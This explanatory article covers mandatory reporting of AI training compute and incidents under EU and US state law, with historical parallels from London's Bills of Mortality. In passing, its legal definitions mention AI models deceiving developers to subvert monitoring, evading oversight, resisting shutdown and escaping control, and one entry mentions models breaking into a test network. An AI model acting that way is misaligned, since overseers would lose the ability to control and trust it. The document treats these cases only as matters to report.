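# Mandatory reporting of AI compute and incidents to statistical and regulatory bodies

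## What makes a reported figure reliable?

Mandatory reporting of AI compute and incidents legally requires AI developers to tell a public body how much computation went into a model, or that something has gone wrong with one. The European Union and several American states have passed such laws. The idea comes from older fields, where hospitals report severe harm to patients, airlines report certain collisions, and officials count the reports to see whether a danger is growing.

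A total compiled from company reports can mislead even when every company obeys the law, for example because the law covers too few companies or because nobody noticed half of the events. Statisticians encountered these problems long before language models existed, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

### Training compute and incidents

Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^26 FLOP. Legislators have set compute thresholds, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above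 which a legal duty applies.

States want training compute figures mainly because they cannot directly measure how capable, and so how dangerous, a model will be. The research group Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, and a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. People disagree about how good a proxy it is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in December 2026 that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, because much of the recent gain has come from better algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

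An incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm, or in which the controls on the system fail. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Other sources define these terms differently. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits "incident" to events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. The choice of definition can greatly change the total. In a hospital study that they cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents had harmed nobody, so a hospital that stopped counting such events would see its total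 fall by about four-fifths even if it had become no safer.

The case for collecting incident reports rests largely on the fact that private companies hold most of the evidence about how a model behaves after release, which is when the most serious risks often emerge, as Gailmard, Spence and Ho point out in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025). Anthropic, itself a developer, argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information from inside the companies, and it provides some of its own figures, including some on how it allocates compute.

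### What the receiving office may do with a return

A company that files a return will want to know how the recipient may use it. A statistical body collects returns to publish aggregates and may not use a return against the firm that filed it, whereas a regulatory body collects them to supervise, investigate or punish.

The confidentiality rule for statistical bodies has international backing. The United Nations Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, endorsed by the General Assembly in 2014, makes individual data about people and companies strictly confidential and limits them to statistical purposes (Principle 6). The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009) has the same rule, and its preamble explicitly rules out administrative, legal and tax uses. In the United States, under *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, an official who wilfully discloses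 such data faces up to five years in prison. Congress states there that statistics become less accurate and complete when the public loses trust in a promise of confidentiality. The definitions in the U.S. Code (2022) class any regulatory or law-enforcement use of an identifiable return as "nonstatistical", and a statistical office that collects data for such uses must notify the public beforehand.

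Enforcement officials have not always accepted the barrier between statistical data and enforcement. Anderson and Seltzer (2005) recount how the Energy Information Administration, the US energy statistics office, believed it could keep the company data it held confidential. In March 1991 the Justice Department concluded that the law required the office to give company-specific data to any federal agency that requested it for official use, including the Justice Department itself. Anderson and Seltzer describe this as one of a long series of such clashes. A firm deciding how frank to be should probably check what the statute protects rather than assume that a statistical office can keep its data confidential.

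Principle 5 of the United Nations Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics lets statisticians draw on administrative records as well as surveys, so they could compile statistics from a regulator's incident reports. But someone has to be given that job. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act trigger individual investigations and go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to consolidate them or share them publicly.

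### Five tests of data quality

The European Union regulation lists seven quality criteria for statistics: relevance, accuracy, timeliness, punctuality, accessibility and clarity, comparability, and coherence. Accuracy, timeliness and comparability matter most for AI reports. Coverage and completeness are not on the list. A failure in either would count as poor accuracy under these criteria, but it is useful to treat them separately because the remedies differ.

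Coverage is the share of relevant developers, models or events that a reporting duty applies to. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A duty that applied only above that threshold would miss these models even if the developer were honest, and only a legislator could fix that. The gap is wider for incident reporting. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide fell outside any incident reporting framework as of May 2026.

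Completeness is the share of reportable events that people actually report when a duty or channel for reporting exists. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, which is a very good result.

The regulation defines accuracy as "the closeness of estimates to the unknown true values". Because the true values are unknown, nobody can check an estimate against them, and sometimes the honest estimate is a very wide range. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection, for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among users in the United States or failed to discourage it. They found twelve matching entries for 2025. Some described one person and others summarised a large group, so the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and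 110,025 harmful conversations. A reported figure of twelve would be correct as a count of entries but would greatly understate the number of harmful conversations.

Timeliness is the gap between an event and the availability of information about it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) puts that gap at days to months for AI incidents, which databases typically record under the date of the report. A cluster of harms in March may therefore appear in the data as an increase in June.

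Figures from different years, places or reporters are comparable if they measure the same thing. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD switched in November 2024 from older machine-learning techniques to language models for deciding what counts, then began relabelling earlier records with the new method. Until the relabelling is finished, any trend that spans November 2024 will partly reflect the change of classifier.

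### From an event to a published count

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a clinic's appointment records. Somebody has to notice the loss and trace it to the agent rather than to an ordinary software fault. The clinic will probably complain to whoever sold it the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. So the complaint may have to go through a vendor before it reaches the developer, who has the legal duty to report the incident.

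Somebody at the developer then judges whether the event is reportable, which depends heavily on the wording of the law. Wei and Heim describe American state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. If the developer decides the event is reportable, someone has to write and file the report. The receiving office checks it, classifies it by kind and severity, and adds it to a count that it may or may not publish.

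Up to the moment of filing, the chain comes down to one line of arithmetic:

reports = events × share detected × share judged reportable × share filed

Each share is a fraction of what the previous step let through. Take an invented year with 100 events, all of which truly meet the legal definition. People detect 60 of them. Companies judge half of the 60 reportable, which leaves 30, and they file reports on 80% of those:

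100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 reports

Completeness is 24%, although no single step lost more than half of what reached it. Now let developers install better monitoring, so that the share detected rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes:

100 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36 reports

The count has risen by half even though the number of events hasn't changed. The count can also stay the same when the number of events rises. If events double to 200 but companies become more worried about lawsuits and file only 40% of what they judge reportable, the office again receives 24 reports (200 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4).

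The formula leaves out false alarms and duplicates, which enter later and push the count up. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has examples of both, though it draws on press coverage and not company filings. One of its entries for 1 December 2026 covers an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks. Another combines what appears to be the same breach with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The breach therefore seems to appear twice, and the labelling software classed the test as realised harm. The monitor also listed a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit among that day's hazards. The monitor can still be useful, but its running total of about 19,500 is the number of entries a classifier accepted.

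### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

Help Net Security, in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Better detection alone would produce the same rise if, for example, the share of incidents detected went from 60% to about 93%.

Mengesha and colleagues name three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. The shares in the formula describe the first, while "events" combines the other two. Even a perfect reporting system, with every share equal to 1, would therefore show a rising count if twice as many people used equally safe products. A health ministry might care a good deal about that increase in total harm, but it would not be evidence that the products had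 become worse.

The limited evidence points weakly towards growing use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds use rising substantially faster. But the comparison has only three annual data points, and the incident index combines real harms with thwarted misuse and allegations in lawsuits. The OECD notes on its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the same monitor, describes the share as stable. Because the divisor is the number of news events about AI, the share is not a rate of harm. A boom in stories about AI investment would lower it even in a year when chatbots hurt more people.

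### A calculated figure can be wrong as well as missing

Unlike an incident, which people can witness, a compute total such as 10^26 operations has to be calculated. Whoever calculates it at the developer may leave out a stage of training or make a wrong assumption about the chips. An inspector might ask about a missing figure but is less likely to notice a wrong one. Outsiders' calculations show that such errors happen. According to McCandlish, as reported by IT之家, people outside Anthropic have generally overestimated the compute behind its models. A developer should do better because it has its own records, but an inspector who checked its number against outside estimates would be relying on figures that Anthropic, at least, considers too high.

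A correctly calculated total for training compute can also be a poor guide to a model's capability. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI objects to adding all training FLOP into one figure. Developers first train a model on a large amount of data (pre-training) and may then train it further to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that this further training for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-high probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, but added far more capability per FLOP. Two developers could therefore report the same total for models with very different capabilities.

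When a law requires reports only above a threshold, a small error can leave a model unreported. Suppose training a model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but its developer calculates 0.9 × 10^26. The figure is a quarter too low, which might do little damage in an average over many models. But if the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the developer concludes in good faith that it has no duty to report.

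## What must AI developers report today, and to whom?

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had enacted laws that require AI developers to report to a public office. US federal law imposes no general reporting duty, although the White House has demanded reports and a bill in Congress would require them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission when a model crosses a compute threshold, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to fine developers only on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its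 first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

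The table summarises the five duties. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section of SB 53. The other state texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* give the same deadlines for reporting incidents in the EU.

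| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Required content | What comes out | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: model notification (Articles 51 and 52) | A general-purpose model meets, or will meet, 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks | Information showing that the model meets the threshold | A list of models, apparently not yet public | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
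| EU: serious incidents (Article 55) | A serious incident involving such a model | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Nine items, seven of them in the first report | No mandate to publish | As above |
| California: SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a model above 10^26 FLOP | Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
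| New York: RAISE Act | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | As in California | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois: SB 315 | As in California | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029; list of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

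### Which models and developers the duties cover

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

Under the three states' laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its duty to report covers only incidents that involve its frontier models. The California and Illinois laws encourage reports about its smaller models but don't require them. Anthropic would therefore not have to tell any of the three states about a critical safety incident involving a Claude model below the threshold, however many people used it.

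Each state also defines a second category, the "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The penalties for failing to report apply only to this group. A start-up that had trained a model above the threshold but earned $100 million would have the same duty to report an incident as OpenAI, but would not face the fine. Few companies can afford such a training run on so little revenue, so there may be few developers in this position for now, but the number could grow as computation gets cheaper.

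New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with the publicly backed Empire AI consortium.

### What counts as a reportable incident

The three states share a definition of "critical safety incident", which has four branches:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results;
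- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers or users lose control of a frontier model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

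Three of the four branches therefore apply only after someone or something has been harmed. Only the deception branch covers a failure of controls that hurt nobody, and the developer must then judge whether the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The New York and Illinois texts do not define "loss of control" either. The number of incidents counted under these laws thus depends heavily on what share of events companies judge reportable.

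The European categories are wider. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, serious incidents include:

- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious cybersecurity breaches;
- deaths;
- serious harm to health, including mental health;
- infringements of fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

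If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, the EU treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, and a developer that has signed the Code must report it within five days. California, New York and Illinois count the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury or catastrophe. If an agent deletes a clinic's appointment records and the loss amounts to serious harm to property, the EU would expect a report within 15 days. The three states would expect one only if a loss of control caused a patient bodily harm, or if the agent had deceived its developer in the way the fourth branch describes. A higher number of reported incidents in the EU than in California would therefore not be evidence that AI was more dangerous in the EU.

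### What a report must contain and when it is due

A critical safety incident report in California must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. New York requires the same four elements. Illinois requires developers to provide only the first three, but the reporting form that the agency must create also has to cover internal use.

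These lists do not include the model's name, the number of people harmed, the cause, or how many hours the model had been running. A conscientious developer would probably put some of this in the description. But a statistician tabulating incidents by cause or severity would have to extract it from free text, and some reports would not contain it.

The Commission's template for serious incidents, published in November 2025, yields much more. According to act legal, the first report must contain seven items, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

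1. start and end dates, exact or approximate;
2. the harm and the people affected;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. evidence of the model's involvement;
6. the developer's response;
7. any action the developer recommends to the authorities.

The last two items in the file are a root cause analysis and any patterns from monitoring after release that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses.

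Follow-up requirements differ just as much. Signatories to the Code send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They keep the documentation for at least five years. In the states, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report. A state's records could therefore contain only what the developer knew in the first few days, which might not be much after a complicated failure. New York's office can address this under a clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), that lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including information from after an incident.

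The deadlines also run from different moments. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. If engineers have enough evidence for a reasonable belief on 3 March and confirm the incident on 20 March, New York and Illinois would require a report by 6 March. California's deadline would be 18 March if "discovering" means forming the belief, but 4 April if it means confirming the incident. The recorded delay between an event and its report will partly depend on how these rules are interpreted.

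All three states require developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The disclosure goes to an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency. The texts do not specify whether the developer must also report the incident to the office that compiles the annual figures. If some developers treat the emergency disclosure as a substitute for the ordinary report, those figures could omit the most urgent incidents.

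In Europe, developers may group several similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest, so there can be fewer reports than incidents. According to act legal, one would also expect the template to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without that information, a clerk could count three reports on the same incident as three incidents.

These European details bind only the Code's signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Article 55 itself requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Meta declined to sign, as Kodama and Chen note, so its reports need not follow the Code's timetable, but it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

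### The separate European duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act contains another reporting duty, for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices. They would report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. This duty could cover many more companies than the rules for the largest models.

The Article 73 reporting duty's start date is less certain. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites the Commission. The article does not mention Article 73 by name. The reporting duty has probably been postponed in practice too, because it applies only to high-risk systems, but a company should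 check the amended regulation before relying on that.

The national authorities may need the extra time anyway. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission their single point of contact for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing.

### Does any law require a compute figure?

The three state laws use compute only to determine who has to comply, and none requires a developer to report how much it used. The threshold covers the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer still has to calculate the total.

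The other documents the states require do not include compute figures either. Before or when releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. In New York and Illinois, they must also file a disclosure statement with the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The statement must contain "all the information required by" the receiving office, so either state might be able to add a compute question to the form without a new law. New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026 and wants large developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that quotes the governor's announcement.

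The disclosure statements could help a statistician even without compute figures. Illinois must publish a list of the large developers that have filed one, and anyone who knows the industry can check it for missing names. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The EU comes closer to collecting compute data. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a notification to include "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the condition in Article 51. When that condition is the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the developer must supply some evidence about compute. Annex XI of the Act also lists training compute among the contents of the technical documentation, which the AI Office can request.

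The compute figure a developer notifies may be a forecast. The two-week deadline runs from when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. If a developer decides on 1 March to start a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 20 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, before training begins. The run might later stop early or grow, so an office that wanted to know the compute actually used would have to ask again afterwards.

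Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how many models developers have reported to the Commission, or check those notifications for completeness against independent estimates of which models exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may designate a model that its developer has not reported, but only if someone notices the model.

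### Who reads the reports and what the public learns

All the receiving offices are regulatory bodies or work closely with one. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every incident report, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York's office must consider passing reports on to the state's Attorney General. In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. None of these reporting provisions stops officials from using a report against the company that filed it, whereas a statistical office would have to rule out that use. The Commission has stated that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal points out that nobody yet knows whether that will hold in practice.

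California, New York and Illinois exempt the incident reports they receive from their public records laws. Each state must produce a yearly summary for its governor and legislature with "anonymized and aggregated information". This requirement starts on 1 January of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so no state has yet had to produce a summary.

These summaries will cover incidents that the office has "reviewed". Developers and members of the public can both file reports, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs both groups to one portal. The offices must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so two states that receive the same number of public reports could publish different totals because one had more staff to read them. The offices must also leave out anything that would compromise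 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few companies above 10^26 FLOP, a detailed breakdown might identify the developer, so the published tables may have to be coarse.

Readers will not be able to add the states' incident counts together, because one incident at one company could require reports to California, New York and Illinois. The three states' anonymised summaries would not show whether the reports described one event or three.

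A federal reporting system could create another gap. All three laws let a developer comply by following a federal reporting standard that the state has designated as equivalent. New York requires developers that do this to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. The California and Illinois provisions don't require this, so those states' incident counts could fall sharply in the year companies switched to federal reporting, even if the number of incidents did not change.

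Illinois has the strongest outside check. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which Dunne says no other American jurisdiction requires. But the audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency, not the separate part on incident reporting. An auditor would look at the developer's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, since the framework must describe them, but the act does not require the auditor to search for incidents that the developer failed to report.

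The case for starting with reports is that governments know too little to write detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but adds that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California may expand its requirements. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by 16 November on broader incident reporting, among other topics, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

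### The federal government: an abandoned compute report and a new demand

The United States briefly had a federal programme for collecting information about large training runs. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks to share safety test results with the government before release. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later state bills to this order. Shepardson's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers* describes a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, which would have required developers to report regularly on their frontier model work, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities. The proposed rule also covered large computing clusters, which no current state law does.

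The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had run a pilot survey of developers earlier that year. The results do not appear to be public, so they provide no baseline for later figures. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised the rule.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that in September 2026 US federal law still imposed no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Some general laws apply to particular cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. A company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there was no breach and no loss to investors or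 consumers.

A few weeks later, in October, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The demand seems to rest on political pressure, since no statute appears to back it. Developers may well comply anyway, but officials could not infer much from the absence of a report.

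The day after the task force's first formal meeting, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also defines near misses and provides channels for sharing them. The guidance does not treat an outside attacker directing the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, as the primary cause of a control incident. Its definition requires much less harm than the state definitions do, but sets stricter conditions on who caused the event.

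### The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would make reporting a federal duty. Under the text of 23 June 2026, a developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity had occurred. The Secretary would decide which models to cover using "capability or other thresholds", which could include compute but would not have to.

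Reportable activity would include a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown, as well as credible attempts to steal its weights. It would also include near misses in which luck or a third party, rather than the developer's own safeguards, prevented serious harm. Developers would also have to report certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with biological weapons. Discovering such a capability is not an incident in the ordinary sense, so a total that combined discoveries with events would be hard to interpret.

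The bill's confidentiality rules are closer to those of a statistical office than any state law's are. No federal, state or local government could use a report to regulate the reporting company or bring an enforcement action against it, and the report could not serve as evidence against the company in court. Officials could still act to prevent a danger and enforce the reporting duty, and the company would remain liable for conduct that others proved with independently obtained information. A company that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

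Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would inform congressional leaders and selected committee chairs of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing, but the department would not have to publish any statistics. The states, by contrast, will produce yearly summaries from the reports they receive, and officials may use those reports against the companies that file them.

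The state systems might also end before they produce a data series. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed a version that overrode state incident-reporting rules, California could have to stop collecting data after one or two annual summaries, and Illinois might never publish its first, which is due in January 2029.

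## How did births, deaths and infectious diseases come to be counted?

No American state has yet published a yearly summary of AI incidents, so nobody can say how good those figures will be. Births and deaths have been counted for much longer. Over some four centuries, clerks, doctors and statisticians repeatedly found out why events were missing from their registers, and governments changed the rules in response, often decades later.

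In England this history starts with an order of September 1538, described in Encyclopaedia Britannica's 1860 article *Registration*. Thomas Cromwell, a minister of Henry VIII, told every parish to keep a register book in a chest with two locks. Each Sunday the clergyman had to enter the past week's weddings, christenings and burials in front of a churchwarden. The locks and the witness presumably made tampering harder, but the register was a list of names, and nobody had to count the entries.

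### London's Bills of Mortality

The Bills of Mortality, which gave the number of burials and christenings in London, seem to have begun in 1592, when plague gave Londoners a reason to want such totals. They lapsed, resumed after the plague of 1603, and came out weekly from December of that year. John Graunt, a London draper, published the first statistical study of them in 1662, and *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty* reprints the fullest edition of his study.

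Graunt explains how a death got into the Bills. The sexton, who dug the graves, heard of it first and told the searchers, older women who had sworn an oath of office. They viewed the body, asked questions and told the parish clerk what the person had died of. Every Tuesday night the clerk took the week's burials and christenings to the hall of the Parish Clerks' Company, where staff compiled the totals on Wednesday. The printed Bill went out on Thursday to households that paid four shillings a year. A death could appear in print within about a week, which is faster than many AI incidents reach a database today.

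The printed Bills included the cause of death from 1629, but this was their weak point. The searchers had no medical training (Newton, 2012, *Parochial Registration and the Bills of Mortality*). Critics at the time called them too old and simple to tell one disease from another, and accused the clerks of neglecting their returns. Bell's *Some Objections against the Bills of Mortality Answered* tried to rebut both charges.

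Graunt asked which causes of death an untrained person could identify correctly. Anyone could see that a man had drowned or that a child was stillborn. For many purposes it was enough to know that a body was very lean, even without a physician's name for the disease. He therefore trusted some rows of the table and investigated others. Sorting AI incidents this way would also help. Most people would agree on whether somebody had died, but far fewer on whether a model's deception had shown an increased risk of catastrophe.

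### Why so few Londoners seemed to die of syphilis

Over twenty years the Bills listed 229,250 deaths, only 392 of them from the "French pox", or syphilis. Graunt found this hard to believe, because by common report a large share of men had caught some form of the disease. He found that the clerks of two parishes, St Giles's and St Martin's in the Fields, had reported all 392. He understood that most of the worst brothels were in those parishes. Deaths in the hospitals that treated syphilis were recorded as "ulcers and sores".

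Graunt concluded that the searchers named syphilis only when the dead person was hated or had lost their nose to the disease. They recorded the others under "consumption", meaning wasting away. This was partly an honest mistake, since syphilis also left a body emaciated and the ulcers tended to disappear after death. But Graunt also blamed "the mist of a Cup of Ale" and a bribe of two groats (eightpence) instead of the searchers' normal fee of one.

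The total number of deaths could still be right, because each of these people had a burial and a line in the Bill. The recorded cause was wrong in a predictable direction, because the family wanted to hide the real one and was paying the person who wrote it down. An AI developer that classifies its own incidents has a similar interest in how they are labelled. Graunt's clue was that all the reports came from two clerks, and a statistician could look for the same pattern among developers.

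He also thought that the Bills understated deaths from plague, the disease they existed to track. He compared plague deaths with deaths from other causes in the same years, and estimated that a quarter more people had died of plague than the Bills showed.

### New diseases and new names

Some changes in the table came from how deaths were classified, not from changes in health. The Bills listed 52 deaths from convulsions in 1629 and 709 in 1636. Graunt noticed that deaths under "chrisoms and infants", a heading for very young babies, had meanwhile fallen from 2,596 to 1,895. The two headings together came to 2,648 in 1629 and 2,604 in 1636, so he attributed the change to "a confusion in the Accounts". Someone who looked only at the figures for convulsions could have mistaken the rise for a new disease of infancy.

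Rickets first appeared in the Bills of Mortality in 1634, with 14 deaths, and reached 521 by 1660. Graunt asked whether the disease was new or only its name, and looked for an older heading that might have included it. The best candidate was "livergrown", but that had 82 deaths in 1633 and 77 in 1634, so the rickets deaths had not simply been moved from that heading. He decided that the disease was new but admitted that the first year's figures made "but a faint Argument".

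Death counts can mislead when the names for causes of death change, as the later history of rickets suggests. By 1800, London was recording less than one death a year from rickets. Yet archaeologists have found signs of the disease in 15–20% of the skeletons they have analysed from London burials of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, and the city's smog, which blocks the sunlight that prevents rickets, was getting worse. Newton concludes that the word "rickets" fell out of use as a cause of death.

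The share of infant deaths attributed to convulsions also differed between parishes. In 1800–02, it was about 55% in the Whitechapel burial register and about 80% in neighbouring Wapping. Newton suggests that a parish's terms for causes of death may have changed when a searcher died and was replaced, and that changes in a handful of large suburban parishes could have shifted the figures for all of London. A count of AI incidents would have the same weakness if a few large developers supplied most of the reports and one of them changed its internal definitions.

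### The missing christenings

Birth records were worse than death records because the clerks counted christenings instead of births. Until 1642 the numbers of christenings and burials were about equal. In 1659 the Bills showed 14,720 burials and only 5,670 christenings, although plague killed just 36 people that year.

Graunt estimated the true figure from events that accompany births. In 1631, when the register was in better order, there were 8,288 christenings, 410 miscarriages and stillbirths, and 112 deaths of women in childbirth. In 1659 the clerks recorded 421 miscarriages and stillbirths. If these bore the same proportion to births as before, there should have been about 8,500 christenings:

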